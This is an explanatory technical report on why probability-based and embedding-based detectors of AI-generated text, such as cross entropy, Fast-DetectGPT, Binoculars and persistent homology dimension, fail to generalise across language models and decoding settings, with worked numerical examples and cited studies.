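# Why hand-crafted statistical features of AI-generated text generalise poorly across language models

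## How text detectors work and what it means for one to generalise

A detector of AI-generated text is a program that labels a passage "human" or "machine", or gives it a score that someone later converts into a label. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) lists moderation systems, educational platforms and misinformation filters as the usual settings. Detectors are in demand partly because people are bad at recognising AI-generated text unaided. *Detecting AI-Generated Text*, a survey by Fraser, Dawkins and Kiritchenko (2024), collects several studies in which readers did little better than guessing. Teachers of English as a second language scored 61% on student essays, and 67% after some practice.

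Many detectors use a formula chosen in advance to reduce a passage to a single number. This number often separates human from machine writing well for the language models on which the formula's inventors tested it. On text from another model, it may separate them less well, or even rate human writing as more machine-like than the model's output.

### How a language model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities for the next token. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) gives an example with a three-word vocabulary. After "The dog chased", the model gives "cat" a score of 2.0, "ball" 1.0 and "car" 0.1. Softmax raises *e* to each score and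 divides each result by their total, which gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099. The program then draws one token at random using these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

The same computation works on text the model did not write. Given a student's essay, the model assigns each word a probability based on the words before it, and much of detection relies on these probabilities.

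Whoever runs the model can change how it chooses tokens. The most common control is temperature, a number that divides the scores before softmax. At temperature 0.5 the probability of "cat" rises to about 0.86, and at temperature 2 it falls to about 0.50. Low temperatures therefore produce text with low surprisal, which is the negative logarithm of a token's probability (Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues, 2024, *Text Generation*). Other settings exclude improbable tokens altogether. Top-k sampling draws only from the k most likely tokens, and nucleus sampling draws from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to a chosen total, such as 0.9. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Slides for the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* lecture show how different methods continue the opening "The city of Paris is". Greedy decoding gives "the capital of France", nucleus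 sampling gives "known for its stunning architecture", and sampling from the whole vocabulary gives "accordion Tuesday gravel".

Each of these settings changes the statistics of the output without changing the model itself. In this report, *generator* therefore means a language model together with its decoding settings, so one model at two temperatures counts as two generators. The *scoring model* is the language model that a detector uses to assign probabilities. It is usually different from the model that wrote the text, because the detector's user seldom knows which generator was used and, even then, the owners of many commercial models do not release the probabilities.

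Training adds another source of variety. A base model has learned only to continue text. Developers turn it into a chat-tuned model by training it further on instructions and on people's ratings of its answers. This changes the probabilities it assigns to tokens enough to disrupt a detector that uses the model for scoring. Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood*, scored the same texts with the base model Falcon-7B and with its instruction-tuned version. The average score of the machine texts barely changed, from 4.57 to 4.62, but the average for human texts rose from 0.06 to 1.49, which narrowed the gap by about a third.

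Inside the network, each token also becomes a long list of numbers, called its embedding. Early methods such as word2vec gave a word the same embedding wherever it occurred. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the history of later models, in which the embedding also depends on the surrounding words, so "bank" gets different embeddings in passages about rivers and loans. An embedding of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions. A passage of 300 tokens is then a cloud of 300 points, whose shape one can study geometrically.

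### Hand-crafted and learned features

A feature is a number computed from a text. It is *hand-crafted* if people chose the formula in advance, and *learned* if a training procedure produced it by adjusting weights to separate texts labelled "human" from texts labelled "machine". Average sentence length and cross entropy (the average surprisal per token under a scoring model) are hand-crafted features. A fine-tuned detector, which is a pre-trained language model trained further on labelled texts, uses learned features.

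A feature can be hand-crafted even if computing it requires a neural network. One example is intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent directions in which a text's cloud of embeddings spreads. The embeddings come from a large network trained on a great deal of text, but that network was not trained to tell human text from machine text, and mathematicians devised the formula applied to the embeddings. Intrinsic dimension counts as hand-crafted here because its value does not depend on examples labelled as human or machine.

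This is also why one might expect hand-crafted features to generalise well. A classifier that reads whole texts has hundreds of dimensions to fit, so it can learn the quirks of the particular generators in its training set, whereas a fixed formula has no weights to fit to them. Fraser and colleagues point out that such a classifier needs far more training data than a method with a few features; one of the stronger classifiers in their survey had over 300,000 training texts.

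A single-feature detector still needs some fitting. Papers often call such detectors "zero-shot", meaning that they need no training data, but Fraser and colleagues object that reaching a verdict requires a threshold, and choosing one takes data. Researchers must also decide whether a higher score indicates human or machine text. The detector in *DWT-Fusion* (2026) compares the average scores of human and machine texts in a calibration set and, where necessary, multiplies the score by −1 so that higher means more machine-like. Most papers instead fix the direction by argument or from earlier results, but that also depends on how some set of generators behaved. Researchers also publish formulas that worked on the generators available to them, which is a kind of fitting that no experiment records.

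### How researchers grade a detector

If a higher score means "more machine-like", a detector flags every text whose score reaches the threshold. The detection rate, or true positive rate, is the share of machine texts it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of human texts it flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. The ROC curve plots the detection rate against the FPR for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarises the detector's performance in one number.

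AUROC is also the probability that a randomly chosen machine text scores higher than a randomly chosen human text. A useless score has an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect one has an AUROC of 1. *CrisisFake* (Zhou and Zhan, 2026) notes that a value below 0.5 indicates that the ranking is systematically reversed. Such a score still carries some information, but it tends to be higher for human texts than for machine texts.

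AUROC's weakness is that it averages over thresholds nobody would use, such as one at which a university would flag 60% of honest students. Researchers therefore often also report the detection rate at a fixed FPR, typically 5% or 1%. Detectors with similar AUROCs can have very different detection rates. On the human and unedited machine texts in the HART benchmark, Tang and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.76 for log-likelihood (negative cross entropy) and 0.81 for a score that combines each word's probability with its rank among the alternatives. At 5% FPR, log-likelihood detected 15% of machine texts and the combined score detected 49%.

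A detection rate "at 5% FPR" usually comes from the test set's ROC curve, so its threshold depends on knowing which test texts were human. A real user has to set the threshold beforehand. Zhou and Zhan report results for both kinds of threshold separately, while *DeBERTa-ConPara* and *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators* (2026) use one threshold, chosen on validation data, for every later test. A fixed threshold is a harder test and more relevant to anyone thinking of using the detector.

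### Generator shift and domain shift

A detector generalises if it still works on text that differs from the text used to build or tune it. The difference can be a *generator shift*, where the text comes from another model or decoding setting, or a *domain shift*, where it comes from another topic, genre or source, such as legal documents instead of news.

Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested generator shift and domain shift separately in *C-ReD*, a benchmark of Chinese text. For generator shift, they trained detectors on the output of seven language models and tested them on the output of nine, using the same five genres throughout. For domain shift, they held the generator fixed, using Qwen2.5 and GPT-4o, and trained detectors on one genre at a time before testing them on all five.

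When a test changes both the generator and the kind of text, a drop in a detector's performance could come from either change. Suppose a detector tuned on news articles by model A does badly on film reviews by model B. Model B may write differently, film reviews may be hard to classify whoever writes them, or human reviewers may write like machines. Finding out would require a further test, on news by B or reviews by A. Qing and colleagues trained a detector on question-and-answer text from their own benchmark and tested it on answers from an older collection, where it reached an AUROC of 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.65 for the earlier model davinci-003. The older collection differs from the benchmark in its sources and style as well as its generators, so neither score isolates a cause. The gap between the two scores is better evidence of a generator effect, because both sets of answers come from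 the same collection.

How well a detector generalises also depends on which generator is new. *Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detection in Kazakh, left each of four generators out of training in turn. The detector still caught at least 94.4% of the omitted generator's text at a threshold set for a 1% false positive rate, but it had real trouble detecting text from models built specifically for Kazakh. A claim that a detector works on unseen generators therefore covers only the generators tested, which may be similar to those in training.

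At a fixed threshold, the FPR depends only on the human texts, so a change of generator can affect only how many machine texts the detector catches. If the FPR changes, the human texts must have changed. Tang and colleagues set thresholds for eight detectors at 5% FPR on one benchmark and applied them to another, where the FPR ranged from 3.87% to 30.20%. A difference in length alone can raise the FPR. In *How Short Is Too Short?* (2026), Binoculars, a detector that compares the probabilities of two scoring models, flagged 29% of human passages of 10 tokens when its threshold had been set on passages of 200 tokens.

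### What can go wrong when the generator changes

An idealised example shows how the possible failures differ. Suppose the scores of human texts follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the threshold is 1.645, which 5% of human texts exceed. Suppose each generator's scores are also normal with standard deviation 1, but with their own mean μ. The detection rate is then 1 − Φ(1.645 − μ), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The AUROC is Φ(μ/√2), with √2 in the denominator because the difference between two independent scores has a variance of 2.

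| Mean score of the generator's texts | Detected at 5% FPR | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 0.98 |
| 1 | 26% | 0.76 |
| −1 | 0.4% | 0.24 |

Say that the detector's inventors worked with the generator whose mean is 3. They have an excellent detector.

The generator with mean 1 shows *lost separation*. Its scores overlap so heavily with human scores that no threshold separates the two well. Catching 91% of its texts would require lowering the threshold to about −0.36, at which the detector would also flag 64% of human texts.

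With mean −1, the problem is a *reversed sign*. Machine texts are as far from the human average as before, so the score carries exactly as much information, but they now score as more human than human texts do. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC from 0.24 to 0.76, but would lower it to 0.02 for the original generator. A detector could instead flag unusual scores at both ends, with thresholds at ±1.96 to keep the FPR at 5%. That would catch 85% of texts from the first generator but only 17% from each of the others.

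The third failure is a *misplaced threshold*, which can happen even when the detector ranks texts well. Suppose a developer tunes on a generator with mean 6 and picks the threshold that best balances the two kinds of error. That threshold is 3, which catches 99.9% of machine texts and flags about 0.1% of human ones. If the machine texts then come from the generator with mean 3, the AUROC is still 0.98, but the detector misses half of them. Moving the threshold back to 1.645 fixes this. It is the easiest of the three failures to fix because resetting the threshold takes only human texts and no sample from the new generator.

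Real scores follow normal curves less neatly, but the first two failures do occur, sometimes in a single feature. Tang and colleagues computed log-likelihood under Falcon-7B for eight generators, with about 250 pairs of human and machine texts for each. The AUROC was 0.78 for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, and 0.53, close to chance, for Llama-3.3-70B. For GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller model from the same family as GPT-OSS-120B, it was 0.03, an almost perfect ranking in the wrong direction, and at 5% FPR the score detected none of the model's texts. The AUROC was above 0.5 for the three largest models and below 0.5 for the five smaller ones, though eight generators are too few to attribute this to size. Pooling all eight gives an AUROC of 0.43. On its own, that figure suggests that log-likelihood carries almost no information, although it carries a great deal for GPT-OSS-20B.

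Zhou and Zhan tested whether detectors were failing because of their thresholds or because of their scores. They ran fourteen detector configurations on short social-media posts about disasters and got AUROCs between 0.402 and 0.517. They then chose new thresholds using 6,000 separate disaster posts. This cannot change an AUROC, since it leaves the order of the texts the same, and it did not fix the detectors. With the FPR held near 5%, the best configuration detected 3.6% of machine posts. At a threshold meant to balance the errors, one detector flagged 83.5% of machine posts and 88.3% of human ones. These results show that the problem was in the scores. They do not show that the generator caused it, because the posts were also shorter and rougher than the prose on which such detectors usually run.

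### Why false accusations weigh more

Missing a machine-written text generally leaves things as they would have been without a detector, but a false alarm can harm an individual writer. Tang and colleagues warn that in a school or workplace, one can damage the writer's reputation or lead to disciplinary action, and they want human review and independent evidence before anyone judges misconduct. This potential harm is the main reason for grading detectors at a low FPR. The balance differs in the disaster setting, where a false alarm could cause a genuine call for help to be discarded, but an undetected fake request could send a rescue boat to the wrong address.

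Generator shift makes a detector's accusations less reliable, even though it does not change the FPR. Suppose the detector from the table checks 1,000 essays, 50 of them machine-written. It flags about 48 of the 950 human-written essays whichever generator the students used. If that generator has mean 3, the detector also flags 46 of the machine-written essays, so roughly half its accusations are correct. If the mean is 1, it catches 13, and nearly four in five accusations are false. If the mean is −1, it will most likely catch none, in which case all its accusations are false.

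## Cross entropy and other scores from token probabilities

Some of the oldest hand-crafted detection features are calculated from the probabilities that a scoring model gives to a text's tokens. The reasoning is that a language model picks probable words more consistently than people do, so its writing should be easier for a language model to predict. Fraser and colleagues describe AI-generated text as low in perplexity and entropy, but only when these are measured with the generating model's own probabilities, which a detector seldom has.

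### The basic scores

Let qᵢ(v) be the probability that the scoring model q gives to token v at position i, given the text before it, and let xᵢ be the token in the text at that position. The usual scores for a text of L tokens are as follows.

| Score | Formula | Usual sign of machine text |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood | (1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ) | high |
| Cross entropy | −(1/L) Σᵢ log qᵢ(xᵢ) | low |
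| Perplexity | exp(cross entropy) | low |
| Rank | (1/L) Σᵢ rᵢ, where rᵢ = 1 + the number of tokens v with qᵢ(v) > qᵢ(xᵢ) | low |
| Log-rank | (1/L) Σᵢ log rᵢ | low |
| Predictive entropy | −(1/L) Σᵢ Σᵥ qᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v) | disputed |

Cross entropy is measured in nats because the logarithms are natural. Log-likelihood, cross entropy and perplexity put texts in the same order or its exact reverse, so they have the same AUROC once the direction is right. A token's rank depends only on how many other tokens the model gave a higher probability, not on the probability itself. Taking the logarithm of each rank keeps one token ranked 5,000th from dominating the average. *DetectLLM* (2023) introduced LRR, which is cross entropy divided by log-rank and tends to be higher for machine-generated text.

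Cross entropy depends on which tokens the writer chose, whereas predictive entropy depends only on how spread out the model's predictions were. In the earlier example, a model predicted "cat", "ball" or "car" after "The dog chased". The surprisal is 0.42 nats if the text continues with "cat" and 2.31 nats if it continues with "car", but the predictive entropy at that position is 0.85 nats in both cases. The writer's choice affects predictive entropy only at later positions, by changing the context.

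Researchers have disagreed about whether high or low predictive entropy indicates machine text. The original hypothesis was that a model's predictions would be confident, and so low in entropy, on machine text. *DetectGPT* (Mitchell, Lee and colleagues, 2023) found the opposite more often than not for models such as GPT-2, so it treated high entropy as the sign of machine text. *Fast-DetectGPT* (Bao, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) applied the same rule to ChatGPT and got an AUROC of 0.27, below the 0.5 expected by chance, so low entropy was the better sign for that generator.

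### Why the score depends on the generator

Suppose a generator p chooses the next token in some context. The expected surprisal under the scoring model q is −Σ p(v) log q(v). Adding and subtracting log p(v) inside the sum splits it in two:

−Σ p(v) log q(v) = −Σ p(v) log p(v) + Σ p(v) log [p(v)/q(v)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the generator's own choices, which is high when it spreads its probability over many tokens. KL(p‖q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the extra surprisal that comes from q's predictions differing from p's. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are identical. If h is the distribution of what human writers put in such a context, human text has expected cross entropy H(h) + KL(h‖q). The gap between human and machine text is then

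[H(h) − H(p)] + [KL(h‖q) − KL(p‖q)],

with each term averaged over the positions in the text concerned. "Low means machine" works only while this gap is positive. When someone switches to a new generator, the human terms stay the same but both terms containing p can change, and nothing keeps their sum below the human value.

An example with a three-token vocabulary shows this. The scoring model gives the tokens probabilities q = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), and the three writers choose among them as follows.

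| Writer | Token probabilities | Entropy | Divergence from q | Cross entropy under q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat model | 0.90, 0.08, 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.50 |
| Human | 0.60, 0.25, 0.15 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| Base model | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 1.03 | 0.09 | 1.12 |

A detector that flags low cross entropy catches the chat model but ranks the base model as more human than the human writer. The human writer's choices are the closest of the three to q, but human text still has the middle cross entropy because the differences in entropy are larger than the differences in divergence. Two other basic scores, average log-rank and LRR, also rank the base model as more human than the human writer. For the chat model, the human writer and the base model respectively, the average log-ranks are 0.08, 0.34 and 0.43, and the LRR values are 6.4, 2.8 and 2.6.

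Each token in a text depends on the ones before it, so the ordinary law of large numbers does not apply directly. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (Radvand, Duenyas and Tewari, 2025) nevertheless proves that a text's cross entropy settles around the expected value for its generator and scoring model, and that the probability of a given deviation falls exponentially with the text's length. *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers* (Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai, 2024) shows that when a model scores its own output, the limit is the average entropy of the model's token distributions.

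Longer texts therefore make the score more consistent but don't correct its direction, so the detector more reliably rates human text as more machine-like than the base model's text. If the tokens in the example are independent, a normal approximation gives an AUROC of 0.26 for 20-token texts by the base model, 0.08 for 100 tokens and 0.006 for 300.

The base model is also harder to detect by any method. *Limits of Detecting Text Generated by Large-Scale Language Models* (2020) analyses the best possible test, which uses both the human and the machine distributions. At a fixed false positive rate, the share of machine texts it misses shrinks roughly as exp(−n·KL(h‖p)) for n independent tokens. In the example, KL(h‖p) is 0.34 for the chat model and 0.02 for the base model, so the best test needs about seventeen times as much text to detect the base model equally well. It would still rank the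 texts in the right order, unlike cross entropy under q.

### DetectGPT: comparing a text with its rewrites

A passage about an obscure subject has high cross entropy whoever wrote it. DetectGPT tries to cancel this out by comparing the passage with slightly altered versions of itself. It works in four steps:

1. Mask random two-word spans until 15% of the words are hidden, and have T5, a model trained to fill in blanks, replace them. Repeat this to get 100 rewrites.
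2. Compute the log probability of the original and of every rewrite under the scoring model.
3. Subtract the rewrites' average from the original's value, and divide by the standard deviation of the rewrites' values.
4. Flag the passage if the result exceeds a threshold.

The hypothesis is that a model's own text sits near a local peak of its probability function, so almost any small change makes it less probable. A human passage is not near such a peak, so rewriting it may raise or lower its probability. Mitchell and colleagues show that the average drop in log probability after small changes approximates a measure of curvature. If f is the log probability and z is a small random step in a space of meanings, then f(x) minus the average of f(x + z) is about −½ times the sum of f's second derivatives at x. A large positive difference means the function curves downwards around the passage.

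The rewrites have to be plausible text for this to work. Random words would make any passage less probable, including a human one. Mitchell and colleagues found that random replacement performed poorly and that larger T5 models performed better. Because the rewrites keep the original's subject, the subtraction removes most of the effect of an obscure subject.

The method is slow because the scoring model has to process every rewrite from the beginning. It is also designed for text that the scoring model itself generated, since a passage at a peak of one model's probability function may not be at a peak of another's.

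### Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars: comparing each token with its alternatives

Fast-DetectGPT replaces DetectGPT's rewrites with alternatives to single tokens. At each position, it keeps the original text before that point, draws other tokens that could have come next, and compares their log probabilities with that of the token in the text. The alternatives don't affect later positions, so one pass through the text is enough. On news texts from five models, Bao and colleagues found that DetectGPT took about 22 hours and Fast-DetectGPT took about four minutes.

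The alternatives can come from a second model, s, called the sampling model. Bao and colleagues drew 10,000 alternatives by default, but the average also has an exact formula. The score's numerator, per token, is

average over positions of [−Σᵥ sᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)] − cross entropy of the text under q.

The first term is the surprisal expected if s had chosen the tokens, and the second is the surprisal of the tokens actually in the text. Fast-DetectGPT then divides by a standard deviation. This step matters little. When Wang, Rushing and colleagues (2026) removed it in *Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection*, the average AUROC changed by at most 0.007.

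When the same model is used for both roles, the numerator is predictive entropy minus cross entropy. After "The dog chased", "cat" contributes 0.85 − 0.42 = +0.43, "ball" −0.57 and "car" −1.47. The average of these contributions, weighted by the model's probabilities, is exactly zero. Text generated by the scoring model with plain sampling at temperature 1 and no hidden prompt should therefore score about zero.

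Bao and colleagues found that human passages clustered near 0 and machine passages near 3. Machine text can score that high if its generator favours probable tokens more strongly than plain sampling from q would, or if the baseline comes from a sampling model whose choices are less probable under q. In either case, the size of the gap depends on the particular generator and scoring models.

Binoculars, which Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, divides the same two quantities instead of subtracting them:

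Binoculars score = cross entropy of the text under q ÷ average over positions of [−Σᵥ sᵢ(v) log qᵢ(v)].

The numerator is the logarithm of the text's perplexity, and the denominator is the logarithm of what Hans and colleagues call cross-perplexity. By default, q is Falcon-7B-Instruct, a chat-tuned model, and s is Falcon-7B, its base version. The two must share a vocabulary so that their probabilities can be compared token by token. A score below 0.901 indicates machine-generated text. Human texts average around 1, and random strings of tokens around 1.35.

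A low Binoculars score means that a model like Falcon could easily have produced the text, but a human may still have written it. The US Constitution scores 0.76, well on the machine side, because it appears so often in language models' training data. Three of the eleven famous texts that Hans and colleagues tested fell below the threshold for machine text.

Both methods cancel out the difficulty of the context. Where many continuations are plausible, the expected surprisal rises along with the actual one, so their difference or ratio stays roughly level. The score then reflects how the writer chose among the continuations, which still depends on the generator. In the three-token example, all the writers share one context and therefore one baseline, which is 0.80 when q fills both roles. The Binoculars scores are 0.62 for the chat model, 1.20 for the human and 1.40 for the base model, so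 a threshold that separates the chat model from the human would still classify the base model as human.

### Temperature and other decoding settings

A user can move the cross entropy of a model's text from below the human value to above it by raising the temperature. If the generator in the example is q itself, a temperature of 0.5 turns its probabilities into (0.91, 0.07, 0.02), almost the same as the chat model's. A temperature of 2 gives (0.52, 0.28, 0.20), close to the base model's. As the temperature rises from 0.5 to 2, the text's cross entropy under q rises from 0.49 to 1.09, passing the human value at a temperature of about 1.4.

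*How Sampling Affects the Detectability of Machine-written texts* (Dubois, Yvon and Piantanida, 2025) found the crossing much lower for a real model. It compared 2,000 human texts from eleven domains with Llama-3.2-3B's responses to matching prompts under 37 decoding settings. The human texts had a perplexity of 14.3, while the model's had 2.6 at temperature 0.5, 11.1 at 0.9, 38 at 1.0 and 612 at 1.1. A mild repetition penalty, which makes tokens less likely once they have appeared, raised the perplexity to 108.

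Sampling settings that exclude improbable tokens generally make detection easier. Mitchell and colleagues found a slight average improvement with both top-k and nucleus sampling. In *DetectLLM*, log-likelihood and log-rank improved more with nucleus sampling than with top-k, while LRR improved about equally with both.

The refined scores work very well at low temperatures but not at high ones. Their baseline is what the scoring models would do at temperature 1, and a generator at a higher temperature picks less probable tokens than the baseline allows for. In tests by Dubois and colleagues, the AUROC of Binoculars was 0.99 at temperature 0.5 and 0.02 at 1.1. When they replaced q with an average of all 37 decoding settings, the AUROC at 1.1 rose only to 0.03. *Unveiling Spectral Mechanisms in Training-Free LLM Text Detection* (2026) also reports that scores can invert at temperatures above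 1.2.

Dubois and colleagues suggest adding a second threshold so that Binoculars also flags unusually high scores. This could work where human and machine scores are well separated. It would not help Fast-DetectGPT with the repetition penalty, which made its human and machine scores overlap heavily.

The reversal at high temperatures may matter less in practice than it appears from the numbers, because the output drifts into nonsense that a reader would notice. Settings that remove only the least probable tokens and keep the vocabulary about as varied as in human writing are more worrying, because people could choose them without trying to evade a detector. For one such setting, Binoculars had an AUROC of 0.77.

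### Chat tuning

Chat tuning often concentrates a model's probability on fewer continuations, which lowers H(p) and makes the text easier to detect. Bao and colleagues suspected this when Fast-DetectGPT did better on ChatGPT than on the earlier GPT-3. But chat tuning also introduces phrasing and formats that are unlikely under a base scoring model, which raises KL(p‖q). The net effect can go either way. Log-likelihood ranked texts from GPT-OSS-20B, a chat-tuned model, almost perfectly backwards.

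Binoculars partly accounts for chat tuning because it pairs a chat-tuned model with its base version. The denominator splits as before into H(s) + KL(s‖q), so it includes the divergence between the two Falcon models on the text being scored. If a generator's tuning resembles Falcon's, the chat-tuned model will give the generator's choices a higher probability than it would give the base model's, and the score will be low.

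This helps only in part because it measures the effect of a single developer's training on a single model. A chat model from another developer may favour quite different words, and its divergence from Falcon-7B-Instruct adds to the numerator while nothing in the denominator offsets it.

### A scoring model that differs from the generator

KL(p‖q) becomes zero when the scoring model is the one that wrote the text. In the three-token example, this nearly doubles the gap for the chat model, from 0.47 to 0.91 nats. For the base model, the order is still wrong, with a cross entropy of 1.03 nats for machine text and 0.96 for human text. A generator whose choices vary more than a person's can produce less predictable text than a person does, even under its own probabilities.

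With real models, detection usually works better when the scoring model is also the generator. Mitchell and colleagues tested DetectGPT on all nine pairings of three generators with three scoring models, and it worked best when the two were the same. On average, GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were better scorers than the larger GPT-J.

Fast-DetectGPT tolerates a mismatch better than DetectGPT does. Its baseline comes from predictions in the same contexts, so if q is generally uncertain about a kind of text, that uncertainty affects both the text's score and the baseline. On five older generators, replacing the matching models with fixed substitutes lowered DetectGPT's AUROC by 0.08 and Fast-DetectGPT's by only 0.02. But on news text from Llama-2-13B, Fast-DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 0.93 to 0.70, and Bao and colleagues suspect that the substitute had been trained on data too unlike Llama's. The baseline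 can correct for q's general uncertainty but not for q's poor predictions of a particular generator's token choices.

A newer or larger scoring model does not reliably improve detection. Wang and colleagues used nine different models to score the same texts, written by OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct. Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.23 with the recent Gemma 4 31B and 0.83 with the much older Falcon-7B. But Falcon-7B was the worst of the nine for predictive entropy.

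Mismatch can also produce a few tokens with extreme surprisal, which dominate the average. Li, Chakraborty and Tewari (2026), in *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination*, limit how much any one token can contribute, a technique called clipping. They developed it for machine text containing human edits, but note that other researchers have clipped log-likelihoods to deal with mismatched scoring models. Even with clipping, the average will be off if q is slightly wrong about most tokens.

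*Glimpse* (2024) tries to remove the mismatch for commercial models. Their owners may disclose the probabilities of only some tokens, so the method estimates the rest of the distribution and passes it to Fast-DetectGPT or a similar score. After "President", for instance, the known probabilities might be 0.37 for "Joe", 0.24 for "Biden" and 0.11 for "Donald". The method requires the owner to disclose at least that much. Radvand and colleagues list interfaces from OpenAI, Cohere and Google that return token probabilities for at least some models, while Anthropic's does not. The user must also guess which model to query, even though identifying the source of an anonymous essay is part of the detector's task.

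### The missing prompt

A generator's output depends on its prompt, but a detector normally has only the output. Hans and colleagues call this the capybara problem, after the prompt "Can you write a few sentences about a capybara that is an ..." The word "capybara" is expected given the prompt but very improbable without it. If its probability is 1 in 2 with the prompt and 1 in 100,000 without it, omitting the prompt raises its surprisal from 0.7 to 11.5 nats. Human text can also have low surprisal. For example, the continuation of "1, 2, 3," is predictable whoever writes it.

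In the decomposition, the generator's distribution p depends on the prompt but the scoring model's distribution q does not, so the missing prompt adds to KL(p‖q) even when the two models are the same network.

Binoculars was designed to address this problem. GPT-4's answer to the capybara request had a log-perplexity of 2.20 under Falcon, above the average for both human and machine text. Its Binoculars score was still only 0.73, which implies a denominator of about 3.0. That score is safely below the threshold, so Binoculars correctly labelled the passage machine-generated. An odd subject makes the continuation uncertain at many positions, so the denominator rises too. DetectGPT gave the same passage 0.14, just under its threshold of 0.17, and so labelled it human.

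The correction works better for uncertainty spread across the text than for a single surprising word. When "capybara" first appears, the scoring models may spread probability over thousands of words but give this one almost none, so the numerator rises far more than the denominator at that position. Later mentions are easier to predict because the word is already in the text, so the first mention distorts the score of a long answer less than that of a short one.

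Wang and colleagues found that, more generally, an instruction in the generator's prompt can make its text harder to detect. They had OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct continue the opening of a human text, first given only the opening and then with an instruction wrapped around it. They scored both sets of continuations with small Qwen models, leaving out the instruction. On most of their datasets, adding the instruction hardly changed the surprisal of the machine text but lowered the baseline. The difference and the ratio between the two therefore moved towards the human values, and the average AUROC of Fast-DetectGPT dropped from 0.72 to 0.52.

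The baseline fell for different reasons on different datasets. On questions and answers from the forum ELI5, the main cause was lower entropy, meaning that the sampling model concentrated its probability on fewer possible next tokens. On CNN and Daily Mail news, it was lower divergence between the two scoring models. Story writing was the exception, because surprisal rose there as the hidden prompts led to more varied stories. This is much closer to the original capybara problem.

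These results seem to conflict with those of Dubois and colleagues, who found that detection was worse when the two scoring models diverged more. They attribute this to the scores treating a large divergence as a sign of human text. But in the formula, a larger divergence on its own raises the denominator, which makes a text look more machine-like. A likelier explanation is that the settings with high divergence were mostly high temperatures and repetition penalties, where the surprisal of the text rose even faster than the baseline. The outcome depends on the balance between surprisal and the baseline, so the divergence between the scoring models is not enough to predict whether a detector will work.

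The missing prompt only partly explains the failure that Wang and colleagues observed. Giving a chat model an instruction also changes how it writes, so their comparison changed the text itself as well as withholding the instruction from the detector. When they scored the OLMo texts with OLMo's own base and chat-tuned models, still without the instruction, the AUROC of Binoculars rose from 0.52 to 0.92.

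## Intrinsic dimension of a text's embeddings

All the scores in the previous section use token probabilities from a scoring model, which predicts some generators' text better than others'. Another family of features instead measures the shape of the text's embeddings. Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2023) introduced the best-known of these features in *Intrinsic Dimension Estimation for Robust Detection of AI-Generated Texts*. They were looking for a property that stays the same in human writing across subjects and skill levels, and that machine text lacks regardless of the model and sampling method.

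### Degrees of freedom

The intrinsic dimension of a set is the number of coordinates needed to describe small movements within it. A railway track in three-dimensional space has intrinsic dimension 1, even if it winds over hills, because the distance from the station along the track is enough to locate a train. The surface of the sea also lies in three-dimensional space but has intrinsic dimension 2, because locating a ship takes two numbers. A set is a d-dimensional manifold if the neighbourhood of every point in it looks like ordinary d-dimensional space.

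A text's token embeddings may likewise lie close to a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Tulchinskii and colleagues found that texts repeating one token 512 times had the lowest intrinsic dimension, and texts of 512 random tokens had the highest. Ordinary writing falls in between.

The dimension of a finite cloud of points also depends on how closely one looks at it. Tulchinskii and colleagues compare this to observing a spiral galaxy, which is a flat disc of dimension 2 from a distance but closer up has a three-dimensional core and nearly one-dimensional arms. A text provides a few hundred noisy points, so its dimension can only be estimated, and different methods can give different results.

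### The persistent homology dimension

Tulchinskii and colleagues chose the persistent homology dimension (PHD) as their estimate. It is calculated from how fast the length of the minimal spanning tree grows as more points are included. This tree is the set of straight links that joins all the points with the smallest possible total length.

Suppose someone scatters points at random along a straight road one kilometre long. The tree runs from the first point to the last, so its length never exceeds one kilometre, however many points there are. On a square field, n points lie roughly 1/√n apart, and about n links of that length add up to √n. In d dimensions the typical spacing is n^(−1/d), so the total length E(n) grows as n × n^(−1/d) = n^(1−1/d). A theorem from 1988 by the mathematician J. Michael Steele establishes this growth rate for independent random points. Taking logarithms gives

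log E(n) ≈ (1 − 1/d) log n + constant,

which is a straight line with slope k = 1 − 1/d. Solving for the dimension gives d = 1/(1 − k).

The name comes from persistent homology, a technique for studying the shape of data. It joins points that are closer together than some threshold, gradually raises the threshold, and records the values at which separate clusters merge. These values are the edge lengths of the minimal spanning tree, so the calculation requires only the tree.

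Tulchinskii and colleagues compute the PHD of a text as follows:

1. Run the text through an encoder, a model that produces embeddings. For English they use RoBERTa-base. Keep one embedding per token, leaving out the markers for the start and end of the text.
2. Choose eight subset sizes, evenly spaced from 40 tokens up to roughly the whole text.
3. At each size, draw seven random subsets, add up the edge lengths of each one's minimal spanning tree, and keep the median total.
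4. Fit a straight line to the eight pairs (log n, log E). Its slope is k.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 twice with new random subsets, average the three slopes, and compute d = 1/(1 − k).

The algorithm uses medians and repeats because an earlier version was unstable on such small point clouds. Its results varied by up to 35% with the random seed, and some subsets could push k above 1, which makes the estimated dimension negative.

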